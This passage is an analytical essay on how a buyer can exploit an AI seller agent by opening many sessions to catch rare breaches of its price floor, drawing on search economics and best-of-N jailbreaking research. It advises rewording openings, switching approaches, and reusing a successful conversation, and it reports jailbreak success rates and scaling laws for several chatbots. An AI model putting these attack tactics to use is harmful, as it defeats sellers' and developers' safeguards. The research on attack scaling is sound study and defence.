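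| Bell-shaped, standard deviation $27.40 | $947.50 | $905 | $879 | $859 |
| Running example, with a 1% chance of $700 | $947.50 | $889 | $774 | $700 |

When offered prices are spread evenly, they have a lower limit, and the gap between the best offer and that limit shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/N. After the first few dozen sessions, the buyer can gain almost nothing more by opening others.

A normal (bell-shaped) distribution of prices has no lower limit, but prices quickly become rarer further below the mean. Stigler calculated that the lowest of two prices is on average 0.564 standard deviations below the mean, and the lowest of ten is 1.539 below. For larger samples, an approximation in *Accurate approximation of the expected value, standard deviation, and probability density function* (Balakrishnan, Rychtář and colleagues, 2024) gives about 2.50 standard deviations for 100 prices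 and 3.24 for 1,000. By the same formula, doubling the gain from ten sessions takes almost 600 sessions.

The gain grows this slowly because the chance of a price x standard deviations below the mean falls roughly as e^(−x²/2). With N sessions, the buyer can expect to reach prices whose chance is about 1 in N. Setting e^(−x²/2) equal to 1/N gives x = √(2 ln N), so the gain grows roughly with the square root of the logarithm of N. *Representative Action Selection for Large Action Space Bandit Families* (2025) includes a short proof that the expected gain cannot exceed √(2 ln N) standard deviations. For 100 sessions, this limit is about 3.03 standard deviations, somewhat above the actual expected gain of 2.50.

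With a rare large breach, unlike in the other two cases, extra sessions keep saving money until a breach is nearly certain, which takes about 3/p sessions. Each session still saves a little less than the one before. In the running example, the hundredth session lowers the expected price by about 75 cents, compared with about one cent for the even spread. The total fall depends on how large the breach is, and a buyer can learn very little about that from the average price.

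A seller needs to know both how often an agent breaches its floor and by how much. The bell-shaped agent in the table goes below the $900 floor in about 4% of sessions, four times as often as the agent in the running example. But its breaches average only $11, so it costs its seller far less when a buyer opens 100 sessions.

Existing measurements don't settle which shape is realistic. In one set of simulated house sales by Shah and colleagues, the median price was $230,000 and the middle half of the prices spanned about $1,700. If those prices followed a bell curve, their standard deviation would be about $1,260 and the best of 100 would be around $226,850, still above the seller's minimum of $225,000. Suppose instead that one sale in a hundred closed at $215,000. The width of the middle half would hardly change, yet a buyer with 100 attempts would have a 63% chance of getting the house for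 $215,000. (The median and the $1,700 are measured. Both versions of the tail are assumptions.)

### Why choosing the best offer is easy

Best-of-N works only if the buyer can tell which result is best. This is simple for prices, because the buyer's software can read one number from each conversation and sort the list, immediately finding a single $700 offer among 99 ordinary ones.

Researchers who use repeated attempts to answer hard questions often lack such a simple test. In *Large Language Monkeys*, Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024) had a small Llama model answer competition-style maths problems up to 10,000 times each. Between 100 and 10,000 attempts, the share of problems with at least one correct answer rose from 82.9% to 98.44%. But the success rate of methods that had to choose an answer without seeing the solutions rose only from 40.50% to 41.41%. One method took the most common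 answer, which by design ignores a rare correct one. A buyer who accepted the most common price would also discard the breach.

The model in that experiment is old, but the difficulty remains. *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs* (2026) measured what happens when the checker makes mistakes. A model answered 512 school maths questions 32 times each, and a single attempt was right 20.9% of the time. Using a perfect checker to choose from the 32 answers raised accuracy to 77.2%. Reversing 10% of the checker's verdicts at random lowered it to 53.1%, and reversing half made the result no better than choosing at random.

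Computer code is easier to check because it can be run, but tests may not distinguish correct programs from incorrect ones. *Fewer Bits, More Tries* (2026) sampled 500 programs per task and checked them with model-written tests. On one benchmark, the share of tasks for which even the best possible use of the test results selected a correct program was 18.6 percentage points lower than the share for which at least one sampled program was correct.

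Errors in checking do the most damage when success is rare. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026) considers a chooser who picks at random from the answers that a checker has accepted. Suppose one answer in 100 is right, and the checker accepts every right answer and 10% of the wrong ones. Among 100 answers, it will accept about one right answer and ten wrong ones, so the chooser is right about one time in eleven. Generating more answers doesn't improve these odds, because the accepted wrong answers increase in proportion to the right ones. A buyer looking for a breach that occurs in 1% of sessions avoids this problem because prices are easy to read, so the buyer can use nearly every breach that occurs.

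### Offers with several parts

Offers are harder to rank when they include more than a price. One session may end at $920 with free delivery and a two-year warranty, another at $890 with neither, and a third at $930 with an unusually generous return policy. Stigler saw this problem in the car trade, where a dealer with a higher price might provide better service. Xu and Zhu leave it out of their model, which treats all offers below the buyer's price limit as equivalent, but they note that real purchases may also depend on delivery and warranty.

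Software that ranks offers only by price can discard the better one. Zhu and colleagues had GPT-4o extract the current price from each seller message and told it to ignore extras. In one example from their instructions, a seller asks $22,900 and includes a $3,000 warranty, and GPT-4o should record $22,900. This is sensible for an experiment about prices, but a buyer who ranked offers this way would prefer $22,500 without the warranty to $22,900 with it.

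*Proof-Carrying Cognition* (2026) gives a way to estimate how much poor ranking reduces the gain. If the buyer's scores and the offers' true values both follow a bell curve and have a correlation of ρ, best-of-N yields ρ times the gain from perfect ranking. With a correlation of 0.5, the gain from 100 sessions is about 1.25 standard deviations instead of 2.50. By Stigler's figures, a buyer who ranked offers perfectly would gain as much from six sessions.

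Buyers can reduce the problem by putting a dollar value on each part before they start, such as $60 for delivery and $100 for the warranty, and then comparing totals. They can also ask for the same extras in every session and let only the price vary. Neither method will catch a concession the buyer didn't think to ask about. For example, an agent's most expensive mistake may be wrongly promising free repairs for life, and a buyer whose software sorts by price would miss it.

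### What the calculations assume

Both calculations treat sessions within a scenario as independent. If the agent tends to hold firm in all of them or give way in all of them, 100 sessions help the buyer less than 100 independent ones would.

They also assume that p stays the same in every session. A seller might change the agent's instructions partway through, or the buyer might learn something that makes later sessions more productive. Suppose the buyer finds an approach after ten sessions that doubles the breach rate from 1% to 2%. The simple formula doesn't account for this change and gives a 63% chance of at least one breach in 100 sessions, but the actual chance is 85%.

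Finally, the buyer must be able to go back to the best offer after seeing all the others, though this matters less when the buyer is hoping for a rare breach. A buyer who has to accept or refuse each offer on the spot, over up to 100 sessions, can refuse every ordinary price, accept $700 if it appears, and otherwise take the hundredth offer. The chance of getting $700 is still 63%. Otherwise the buyer pays $950 on average instead of about $901, so the expected price is $791.50, only $18 more than if every offer had stayed open.

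The buyer gains only if the seller honours the price, which BMW Toronto was at first unwilling to do. If a seller can cancel every sale below the floor as an obvious error, the breaches are worth nothing to the buyer, and 100 sessions lower the price only to about $901, through the authorised discount.

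## How many sessions are worth opening

A buyer who opens 300 sessions with the agent in the running example expects to pay $710 for the item, plus the cost of the sessions. Suppose a session run by a program costs ten cents in computing, while a person who values an hour at $30 and spends ten minutes on each chat uses $5 worth of time. Both costs are invented, like the agent. *Consumer Search and Social Learning in Agentic Markets* (2026) models the same change in general terms, with an agent that makes each step of a search cheaper by automating a check that used to take a phone call.

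Economists call the buyer's decision a search problem. Each new session takes time or money and may turn up a better price, so the buyer has to decide when to stop.

### Choosing the number in advance

Under Stigler's rule, a shopper keeps collecting quotes until the next one would save less than it costs. In his example, half the sellers charge $2 and half charge $3. The third quote saves 12.5 cents on average and the fourth saves 6.25 cents, so a shopper who pays ten cents per quote should collect three.

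If each session in the running example costs ten cents, the 299th lowers the expected price by slightly more than ten cents and the 300th by slightly less, so the buyer should plan 299 sessions. They cost $29.90 and bring the expected total to about $740. At $5 a session, the best number is five, and the expected total is $931.

Stigler also notes that the saving applies to every unit the buyer takes. If the agent would sell ten items at the same unit price as one, a $5 session costs 50 cents per item, and a buyer who would have stopped after five sessions has reason to open many more.

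The rule's weakness is that the buyer opens all 299 sessions even if the third one produces the $700 offer. Stigler (1984) later acknowledged that most subsequent economists preferred to let the searcher decide after each quote whether to continue. Real shoppers may be closer to the original rule. *Testing Models of Consumer Search Using Data on Web Browsing* (De los Santos, Hortacsu and Wildenbeest, 2012) found that whether people kept looking did not depend on the prices they had already seen, which fits setting the number of searches in advance better than deciding after each quote.

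### Stopping at the first good price

McCall (1970), in *Economics of Information and Job Search*, worked out the alternative for an unemployed person who receives one wage offer at a time. The best policy is to choose a critical wage and take the first job that pays at least that much. For a buyer, the same policy means choosing a price r and accepting the first offer below it. The right r makes the cost of one more session equal to the saving it can be expected to bring:

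c = average of (r − X), counting only offers below r

Here c is the cost of a session and X is the price it produces. An offer above r counts as a saving of zero, because the buyer would refuse it.

At ten cents a session, only the $700 breach is worth waiting for in the example. It turns up in 1% of sessions, so the expected saving from one more session is 0.01 × (r − 700). Setting this equal to $0.10 gives r = $710. The buyer therefore refuses every authorised offer, from $900 to $1,000, and waits for $700. This takes 100 sessions and $10 on average, but the wait varies a good deal.

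At $5 a session, waiting for the breach would cost $500, so ordinary offers matter. The chance that an authorised price is below r is (r − 900)/100, and such a price is on average half of (r − 900) below it. The equation becomes

0.01 × (r − 700) + 0.99 × (r − 900)²/200 = 5

and r is about $924. Roughly one session in four beats that price, so the buyer stops after about four sessions, having spent $20.50 on them and $903 on the item. About 4% of these buyers get the $700 price without having set out to find it.

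| Cost per session | Best fixed number of sessions | Expected total with the fixed number | Stopping price r, also the expected total | Average sessions when stopping at r |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $0.10 | 299 | $740 | $710 | 100 |
| $1 | 71 | $870 | $800 | 100 |
| $5 | 5 | $931 | $924 | 4.1 |

(Each total is the price of the item plus the cost of the sessions.)

If a session costs less than $2, the buyer does best to refuse every authorised price and hold out for a breach. Above $2, the buyer starts to accept ordinary offers. This threshold is the breach rate multiplied by the distance from the floor to the breach price, 0.01 × $200. A seller who knew both numbers could work out how expensive a session must be before this buyer stops holding out for a breach.

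### Preferring the erratic agent

*Optimal Search for the Best Alternative* (Weitzman, 1979) extends the rule to searchers who can choose where to look. Each option has its own critical value, and the searcher tries the option with the highest value first. When an attempt either succeeds or yields nothing, the critical value is the reward minus c/p. The equivalent price is $700 + c/p, which is again $710 when a session costs ten cents.

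One of Weitzman's examples compares two research projects. The first always saves some money and is worth more on average. The second costs more, takes longer and fails four times out of five, but saves far more when it works. The best plan is to try the riskier project first, because the search can end if it succeeds, and the safer project is still available if it doesn't.

The same reasoning applies to a buyer who could get the item from either of two sellers. Suppose one seller uses agent A, whose offers are spread evenly between $900 and $995, and the other uses the agent in the running example, which sometimes breaches. The two agents have the same average price, but at ten cents a session, r is about $904 for agent A and $710 for the other. The buyer should open every session with the second seller.

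### When the buyer doesn't know the breach rate

The discussion so far assumes that the buyer knows how the agent behaves. *Search* (McMillan and Rothschild, 1994) explains that, under this assumption, a buyer who follows the rule never wants to return to a refused offer. Each refusal puts the buyer back in the starting position, so a price that was too high remains too high, and the buyer loses nothing if offers expire. This no longer holds if sessions become more expensive, the agent's behaviour changes, or the buyer learns something along the way.

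A real buyer would have to learn the breach rate. At ten cents a session, holding out for the $700 offer is worthwhile if the breach rate is above 1 in 2,000, since 0.0005 × $200 is ten cents. But a buyer who holds out against an agent that never breaches will keep opening sessions forever. McCall describes a milder version of this mistake, in which job-seekers who overrate their skills stay unemployed too long.

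Suppose the buyer thinks there is a 50% chance that the agent breaches in 1% of sessions and a 50% chance that it never does. After 100 sessions without a breach, the probability that it ever breaches drops from 50% to 27%. After 294, it is about 5%, so another session is worth about 5% of 1% of $200, or ten cents. The buyer should then stop and take the best ordinary offer, provided it is still open.

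*Optimal Stopping vs Best-of-N for Inference Time Optimization* (Kalayci, Raman and Dughmi, 2025) addresses the same problem for software that generates several chatbot replies and keeps the best. Its method makes an optimistic estimate of the stopping threshold from the replies so far and stops when a reply beats that threshold. It matched the quality of generating a fixed number of replies while generating 15–35% fewer. However, the theory behind it requires the searcher to know the general shape of the distribution. In the paper's worked case, the average is enough to determine how common extreme results are. A buyer can't infer how often a rare breach occurs from the average of the ordinary prices, so savings of that size may not carry over.

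The buyer should probably put the stopping rule in code. *Judged Useless, Queried Anyway* (2026) tested how well language models stop searching when their searches turn up nothing useful. When the rule was given in words, only two of the models even partly followed it, and their stopping tracked the evidence about a quarter as closely as when software enforced the rule. Models may also settle too early. *Strategic Bargaining in Multi-Buyer Markets* found that language models selling to several buyers tended to fixate on an early high bid when others would have paid more. A buyer agent with the same tendency would accept $910 in its third session.

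### Opening sessions side by side

Opening sessions one at a time keeps the buyer from opening more than they need, but it is slow. In *Optimal Search*, Morgan and Manning (1985) treat the number of rounds and the number of quotes per round as separate choices. Stigler's rule is the special case with a single round, and McCall's is the special case with one quote per round.

When sessions are cheap, opening them in small batches adds little to the total cost. In the running example, a buyer who opens batches of 20 and stops after the first batch that contains a breach needs 5.5 batches on average. That is 110 sessions, which cost $11, compared with $10 for opening them one at a time. The buyer waits for five or six rounds instead of a hundred. Batches of 100 cost about $15.80 on average and usually finish in one or two rounds.

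A deadline makes batches more attractive. *Optimal Search Auctions with a Deadline* (Lee and Li, 2024) analyses a seller who pays to invite bidders and must sell by a fixed date, which is the buyer's problem with the roles reversed. If bids stay open, the seller should keep the same minimum price until the last round and invite more bidders per round as time runs out, though fewer if there is already a good bid. If bids expire after each round, the seller should use larger batches and accept lower bids, because rejecting them all means starting again with nothing. Without a deadline, inviting bidders one at a time is best in both cases.

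The lowest offers may be the ones that expire. In *Exploding versus Recallable Offers*, Akin and Platt model sellers facing buyers with deadlines and find that some sellers may offer a low price that lapses immediately while others offer higher prices that last. A seller could instruct an agent to make expiring offers too. The buyer would then need to decide on each one during the session, which is easy for a program with a fixed r.

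The buyer may also want to finish before the seller reacts. Suppose the seller notices the repeated visits after 50 sessions and corrects the agent. A buyer who opens sessions one at a time has had a 39% chance of a breach by then, compared with 63% for a buyer who opened 100 at once, before the seller could respond. However, a hundred simultaneous conversations about one item may be easier to notice.

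In *Sequential Decision Making in Parallel Two-Sided Economic Search*, Sarne and Arponen (2007) point out that software can hold several conversations at once more easily than people can, and that doing so is worthwhile when the average cost per conversation falls as the number of simultaneous conversations grows. They also propose that the agent commit to its best option, keep the other acceptable ones waiting, and move to the next only if the first falls through. A buyer could try to accept the $700 offer while holding a $901 offer in reserve, in case the seller refuses to honour the lower price.

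### How many sellers to approach at once

Xu and Zhu's paper on purchasing agents gives the most complete treatment of parallel negotiation. In their model, a platform has already sold the item to a customer. Before a single round of negotiation, it chooses how many negotiations ("threads") to open and sets one price cap for all of them. Sellers accept if the cap is at least their private minimum.

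The platform gains V if it fills the order, before paying for the item, and loses L if it fails. Each thread costs k. Each agreement beyond the first costs d. If the cap is b and each seller accepts with probability q, then after m threads another one adds

(V + L + d − b) × q × (1 − q)^m − k − d × q

A new thread matters only if all m earlier ones fail, which happens with probability (1 − q)^m. The expected benefit of each new thread is therefore 1 − q times that of the one before, while its costs stay the same. Eventually another thread is not worth opening, however many sellers remain.

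In the reference case there are 20 sellers, whose minimum prices average 1 with a standard deviation of 0.30. V is 1.4, L is 0.2, k is 0.01 and d is 0.05. The best plan is 13 threads with a 16% chance each, which requires a cap of 0.648. By the formula, the thirteenth thread brings in about 0.0196 and costs 0.0181, while a fourteenth would bring in only 0.0165. The expected profit is 0.465, compared with 0.092 for a single thread.

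A platform with one thread does best with a price cap of about 1.04, slightly above the average seller's minimum. With 13 threads, it can offer a third less than that average. Xu and Zhu prove that, under fairly mild conditions on the spread of minimum prices, the best cap never rises as the platform adds threads.

The best number of threads depends heavily on the costs. Raising k from 0.001 to 0.06 reduces the best number from 20 to 4, and raising d from zero to 0.20 reduces it from 15 to 9. Across 1,944 combinations of market conditions, the best plan used seven threads on average. Always using one thread captured 61% of the available gain, compared with 86% for always approaching every seller.

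These results come from formulas and simulated orders, not from language models, and the threads went to different sellers. Xu and Zhu also say that the single round is essential, because if a buyer could retry failed negotiations immediately and at negligible cost, negotiating one at a time would do at least as well as negotiating in parallel. A buyer reopening sessions with one agent can often do this. The number 13 therefore doesn't carry over, though each extra attempt still adds less than the one before, and the case for tougher demands still applies.

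### When attempts succeed or fail together

The factor (1 − q)^m is correct only if the sellers' refusals are independent. Xu and Zhu tested what happens when they are not, using a market with slightly more varied prices. With independent refusals, the best plan in that market has 14 threads, each with a 15% chance of success, and earns 0.519. They then added a shock shared by all the sellers, which could represent, say, a rise in wholesale costs, while keeping each seller's individual chance of success at 15%.

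At a correlation of 0.7, the same plan earned 0.042. By the paper's profit formula, the chance of filling the order fell from 90% to about 45%. The platform still got about two acceptances per order on average, but some orders got several and others got none. A planner that allowed for the correlation opened only four threads, offered enough for a 36% chance of acceptance in each, and earned 0.169.

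Other mistakes cost much less. When the planner had to estimate the sellers' minimum prices from only 25 past observations, it lost about 0.069 on average. (A buyer looking for a 1% breach would be worse off with 25 observations, since most such samples would contain none.)

The shift from 14 long shots to four safer attempts agrees with a result about college applications. *Simultaneous Search*, by Chade and Smith, advises applicants who must choose all their colleges at once to take risks and skip the safety school, unless their chances of admission at different colleges are positively correlated.

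If the running example had the same kind of dependence, with a correlation of 0.7, the chance of at least one breach in 100 sessions would fall from 63% to about 14%. The average would still be one breach per hundred sessions, but most buyers would get none and a few would get many.

### What one agent's sessions have in common

A hundred sessions with one seller agent share the model, the system prompt, the floor, the item and usually the buyer's approach. This need not be worse than a correlation of 0.7, because the shared features can set the breach rate without making one session's outcome affect the next. Tosses of a bent coin are independent in the same way, even though the bend affects every toss.

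Only the random word choices, the rounding and their knock-on effects differ between sessions. If these produce a breach in 1% of sessions in a given scenario, the simple formula holds. With a temperature of zero and a fixed script, the sessions differ very little, and the buyer may get nearly the same refusal a hundred times.

The buyer does not know how often the agent breaches in their particular scenario. Suppose the agent breaches in 2% of sessions in half of all scenarios and never in the other half. The average is still 1%, but a buyer who picks one scenario and opens 100 sessions has only a 43% chance of getting at least one breach. Correlation in Xu and Zhu's sense therefore fairly describes the buyer's ignorance about the scenario, even when the sessions are independent.

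*Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* (Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues, 2025) measured this split for agents doing other work. It used the intraclass correlation, the share of the variation in scores that comes from differences between tasks. On GAIA, a set of tasks for general-purpose assistants, that share ranged from 0.304 to 0.774 depending on the model, so about 23% to 70% of the variation came from an agent doing the same task differently on different runs.

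If bargaining agents behaved similarly, each new session would give a buyer plenty of variation to exploit. But rare breaches may behave differently from ordinary scores, and an event that occurs in 1% of sessions is hard to detect from the variance. *Agents Are Systems, Not Models* (2026) separates whether a run succeeded from how well it scored if it did. A study of seller agents could do the same by first recording whether each session ended in a breach, then analyzing the prices in the rest.

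The split also determines whether a bargain lasts. Stigler found a correlation of 0.33 between the February and August 1959 prices of 29 Chevrolet dealers in Chicago, so a shopper who had found a cheap dealer in February had some reason to go back. A buyer who gets a $700 offer because the agent happened to draw an unlikely word learns that such offers exist, but will need another hundred sessions, on average, to get the next one.

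The buyer can change some of the causes that sessions share. When half of all scenarios have a 2% breach rate and half have none, the buyer can switch approach every ten sessions, for instance by claiming a smaller budget or asking about a bulk order. If each approach independently has an even chance of falling in the vulnerable half, ten approaches with ten sessions each give a 62% chance of at least one breach. That is close to the 63% from 100 independent sessions at 1%, and well above the 43% from using one approach for all 100 sessions.

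## How far the comparison with best-of-N attacks holds

Researchers who attack chatbots' safety rules try repeatedly and vary their attempts, like a buyer who keeps switching approach. They have measured the results on a far larger scale than anyone has in bargaining. In a successful attack, called a jailbreak, the chatbot answers a harmful request that its training should have made it refuse.

The arithmetic for repeated attempts at a single harmful request applies almost unchanged to repeated negotiations over a single item. The best-known result of the research on best-of-N attacks, a power law linking success to the number of attempts, mostly does not apply, because it describes an average over many requests.

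### Ten thousand attempts per request

The comparison comes from *Best-of-N Jailbreaking* (Hughes, Price and colleagues, December 2024). The researchers took 159 harmful requests from HarmBench, a standard test set. They sent each one to a chatbot up to 10,000 times, with small random changes, until it gave a harmful answer. A language model graded the answers, and people checked the ones it flagged. An incomplete answer still counted as a success if it gave the user relevant information.

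Asked once in plain words, Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave a harmful answer to 0.6% of the requests, or one in 159. With up to 10,000 altered attempts per request, the figure rose to 78%. It was 89% for GPT-4o and about 50% for Gemini 1.5 Pro, the most resistant of the models tested.

These models date from 2024, but the attack also worked on early reasoning models. The NeurIPS version of the paper, Hughes, Price and colleagues (2025), adds OpenAI's o1 to the list. In an online discussion of *Best-of-N Jailbreaking*, a reply that seems to come from the research team reports a success rate of 69.2% for o1-mini after 3,000 attempts, compared with nearly 90% for GPT-4o-mini.

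These percentages are not estimates of how often a seller agent would breach its price floor. Developers train chatbots extensively to refuse harmful requests, while a seller agent's floor may be specified only in a line of its system prompt. The agent is also supposed to make concessions, so a breach is a concession that goes too far. Both differences might make breaches easier to get than jailbreaks, but nobody has compared the two.

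Hughes and colleagues found that the attack success rate at N, the share of requests for which at least one of N attempts works, roughly follows the formula

−log(success rate) = aN^(−b)

Here a sets the general level, and b sets how quickly extra attempts help. On Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 100 attempts per request succeeded for 41.2% of requests, and 10,000 succeeded for 78.0%. These figures give a b of about 0.28, so ten times as many attempts cut −log(success rate) roughly in half. For 1,000 attempts, the formula predicts a success rate of 62.5%, and the measured rate was 62.7%.

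The 1 − (1 − p)^N formula assumes that every request has the same chance of success on each attempt. If that were true, a success rate of 41% after 100 attempts would imply 99.5% after 1,000, which is very different from the observed rate.

### Random wording and random answers

To find out how much the small changes mattered, Hughes and colleagues also sent each request 500 times without altering it. At a temperature of 1, the success rate with altered requests was 3.5 to 22 times the rate with unaltered ones, depending on the model. After 500 altered attempts, the success rate was 23% on Gemini 1.5 Pro, 57% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 66% on GPT-4o.

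At a temperature of zero, repeating an unaltered request gained almost nothing on any model except Gemini 1.5 Pro. Altered requests still worked well, though after 10,000 attempts their success rate was 0.7 to 27.7 percentage points lower than at a temperature of 1, depending on the model.

A buyer who pastes the same opening into every session is using the weaker form of the attack. Rewording it each time takes almost no effort and may help considerably, though changes that get past a safety refusal may not affect a price. The closest evidence from bargaining comes from Zhang and colleagues, who found that wording had a modest effect.

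Hughes and colleagues then sent each altered request that had worked another 100 times. On average, these requests produced a harmful answer again only about 20% of the time across text, images and speech, and about 30% for text alone. At a temperature of zero, most worked either every time or never.

Success therefore depended on both wording and luck. If a successful opening worked 20% of the time in bargaining, a buyer would need five more sessions on average to get the same price again, instead of the 100 in the running example. So a buyer who finds a breach should save the conversation and try the same opening on the seller's other items.

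Biroli (2026), in *Escaping Alignment*, separated the effect of wording from the effect of chance more systematically, by sending five open models many altered versions of each request and collecting many answers to each version. At first, another answer to the same version helped about as much as a new version. The gains from repeating a version then slowed after 2 to 15 answers, according to the paper's fitted values. A session costs the buyer the same whether the opening is old or new, so the buyer has little reason to reuse an opening that has just failed.

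Attackers can also raise the chance of success on each attempt. When Hughes and colleagues combined their method with another known jailbreak, they needed about 28 times fewer attempts to reach the same success rate on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. A buyer could similarly find a persuasive story first and then repeat it, with variations, in many sessions.

### Why an average can follow a power law

*How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, 2025) explains why the success rate rises so slowly. Its title refers to *Large Language Monkeys*, in which Brown and colleagues had models answer maths problems thousands of times and found a similar power law.

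If a request succeeds with probability p, the chance that N independent attempts all fail is (1 − p)^N, as it is for bargaining sessions. This chance falls exponentially with N because each further attempt multiplies it by 1 − p. Schaeffer and colleagues found that the exponential curve fitted individual requests in the jailbreaking data and individual problems in a set of 128 maths problems.

The power law appears only when requests with very different values of p are averaged together. It can be derived in three steps.

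1. After N attempts, nearly all requests with p well above 1/N have given way, and nearly all requests with p well below 1/N have not. The share still holding out is therefore roughly the share with p below 1/N.
2. Suppose that, close to zero, the density of requests (how thickly they are packed around each value of p) is C × p^(b−1), where C and b are positive constants. Adding up this density from 0 to 1/N gives a share of (C/b) × N^(−b).
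3. The share of requests still holding out therefore shrinks as N^(−b), which is a power law. When this share is small, it is almost equal to −log(success rate), the quantity in the formula that Hughes and colleagues fitted.

The exact calculation averages (1 − p)^N over all requests. It changes only the constant, from C/b to C × Γ(b), where Γ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to fractions.

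Schaeffer and colleagues prove that, under mild technical assumptions, a power law appears for large N if and only if the density has this form near zero. A smaller b means that more requests have success probabilities extremely close to zero, and these keep the average success rate down even when N is large enough for attacks on the other requests to succeed.

If every request has a success probability above some fixed minimum, the average failure rate eventually falls exponentially instead of following a power law. Llama 3 8B illustrates this in the jailbreaking data. Every request succeeded within the permitted number of attempts, so there was no group of extremely resistant requests, and the model's success rate rose faster than it would under a power law.

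Some requests seem harder than others regardless of which model receives them. When Hughes and colleagues ranked the requests by the number of attempts each one needed, the rankings for different models usually correlated at 0.6 to 0.8.

Schaeffer and colleagues suggest that power laws turn up in this research because people who design test sets deliberately include a range of difficulty, and because researchers take more interest in results that form a neat pattern. A shop chooses its stock for other reasons, so its breach rates may be distributed differently.

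### One item or a whole catalogue

The exponential curve applies to a buyer who wants one particular item and keeps using the same approach with the same agent. The breach rates of the seller's other items don't affect that buyer's result. A power law could describe the share of items in a whole catalogue that are breached after N sessions per item, or the share of sellers that are breached.

Suppose breach rates across a catalogue follow a Beta distribution, one of a standard family of curves for quantities between 0 and 1. Beta(0.5, 49.5) has a mean of 1%, matching the breach rate in the running example, but about a quarter of the items have a rate below 0.1% and about one in 40 has a rate above 5%. Near zero, the density is proportional to p^(−0.5), so b is 0.5.

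Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, give an exact formula for this case, which they use to forecast the results of large attacks from small tests. If success probabilities follow a Beta(α, β) distribution, the average chance that N attempts all fail is

Γ(α + β) × Γ(β + N) / (Γ(β) × Γ(α + β + N))

For Beta(0.5, 49.5), the expected share of items that buyers fail to breach in N sessions is almost exactly the square root of 49.25/(49.25 + N). With 100 sessions per item, that share is 0.574, so buyers breach about 43% of the items.

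| Sessions per item (N) | Items breached if every item has a 1% rate | Items breached if rates follow Beta(0.5, 49.5) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 1% |
| 10 | 9.6% | 8.8% |
| 100 | 63% | 43% |
| 1,000 | over 99.9% | 78% |
| 10,000 | almost 100% | 93% |

The distribution is invented, and nobody has measured how breach rates vary across a real catalogue. They probably vary, as the rate of below-cost sales varied with the buyer's budget in the simulations by Zhu and colleagues.

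With one session per item, the two catalogues look identical to the seller. With 1,000 sessions per item, a seller with 1,000 items would expect about 217 to remain unbreached in the varied catalogue and none in the uniform one. Once N is large, halving the number of unbreached items in the varied catalogue takes about four times as many sessions.

A buyer who doesn't mind which item comes cheap can avoid the slow gains from repeating sessions on one item. Someone who plans to resell the goods could open one session for each of 1,000 different items and would have a better than 99.9% chance of at least one breach, compared with 78% if all 1,000 sessions were for one randomly chosen item.

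### What each refusal tells the buyer

A buyer who knows only that breach rates follow the Beta distribution should lower their estimate of an item's rate each time the agent refuses. After N sessions without a breach, the expected breach rate is 0.5/(50 + N). It falls from 1% at the start to 0.33% after 100 refusals and 0.05% after 950.

If a session costs ten cents and a breach saves $200, the buyer should stop after about 950 refusals, when the expected saving from another session has fallen to ten cents.

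A ranking of attacks based on single attempts can also reverse when attackers make more attempts. When Feng and colleagues compared two attacks on GPT-4.1-mini, the method of small random changes did worse than ADV-LLM on the first attempt but had overtaken it by the fifteenth. The same could happen with two ways of negotiating with a seller agent, so a seller who tests each only once might guard against the wrong one.

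### A dispute about the shape of the curve

In 2026, researchers began to disagree about whether the power law holds even for jailbreaks. Halder, Banerjee and Pehlevan (2026) summarise the findings of their paper *Jailbreak Scaling Laws for Large Language Models*, which reports two patterns. When attackers simply repeat the requests, the average failure rate falls as C × N^(−ν), where C and ν are positive constants. This is a power law, which they call polynomial scaling. When attackers add text designed to defeat the model's safety training, the failure rate falls as

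C × N^(−ν) × e^(−μN)

The second factor has little effect at first but eventually dominates. If μ were 0.001, for example, this factor would reduce the failure rate by about 10% after 100 attempts, by 63% after 1,000 and by more than 99.99% after 10,000. Halder and colleagues call this change a crossover from polynomial to exponential scaling.

The proposed explanation is that the average failure rate follows a power law as attempts increase if the attack's chance of success is arbitrarily close to zero for some requests. A strong attack may give even the safest request some minimum chance of success, in which case the average failure rate eventually falls exponentially.

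Halder and colleagues found the crossover in Llama-3.2-3B, a small model. A stronger OpenAI model stayed close to a power law under attack. The full paper reports broadly similar patterns in models with 3 to 70 billion parameters.

In September 2026, Biroli disputed both parts of this account. In tests with 400 harmful requests, the exponent of the supposed power law, which should be constant, rose from about 0.1 at two attempts to more than 2 at several hundred. Biroli argues that the logarithms of the success probabilities roughly follow a bell curve. If so, extremely resistant requests are rarer than a power law requires, and the exponent keeps rising slowly as N grows.

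Biroli attributes the crossover to the size of the test set. Any finite set has one hardest request, and after enough attempts it is the only one on which the attack has not yet succeeded. From then on, the average follows that request's exponential curve. To test this, Biroli recalculated the results for random subsets of the 400 requests. The larger the subset, the later the exponential part began, as the explanation predicts.

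When fitted to at most 100 altered versions of each request, Biroli's model also predicted the results at 10,000 more accurately than either a power law or the Beta distribution used by Feng and colleagues. This counts against relying on the Beta example for very large numbers of sessions, although the general lesson that varied breach rates slow the rise in the average still holds.

The dispute remains open, partly because the two sides studied different attacks. Halder and colleagues used methods that refine the added text step by step, and Biroli says such methods fall outside the model. Biroli's evidence comes from open models with 3 to 9 billion parameters and mainly from one set of requests. Both explanations could also be right, because a strong attack raises the success probability of the hardest request, so a small test set would reach its exponential stage sooner.

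This disagreement doesn't affect a buyer who wants one item, because both sides agree that repeated attempts on a single request follow an exponential curve. It matters more to a seller estimating the risk to a catalogue. A small test set distorts a researcher's results, because its 400 requests stand in for every harmful request that someone might make. But a seller's 400 items may be the whole catalogue, in which case the hardest item is a real limit and the exponential stage is part of the seller's risk.

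But that stage may come too late to matter. If breach rates followed Beta(0.5, 49.5), the most resistant of just 20 items would usually have a rate below 1 in 10,000, so buyers would need more than 10,000 sessions per item before the exponential stage began.

### Prices come in degrees

Jailbreak experiments classify every answer as harmful or harmless, but prices have no such natural dividing line. Offers of $899 and $1 both breach a $900 floor, but the first costs the seller a dollar and the second costs nearly the whole value of the item.

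Each price therefore has its own curve. The next table shows how the chance of success depends on the price that counts as a success. It uses the invented agent whose offers follow a bell curve, with an average of $947.50 and a standard deviation of $27.40.

| Price to beat | Chance in one session | Chance in 100 sessions |
|---|---|---|
| $900 | 4.1% | 99% |
| $875 | 0.4% | 34% |
| $850 | 0.02% | 2% |

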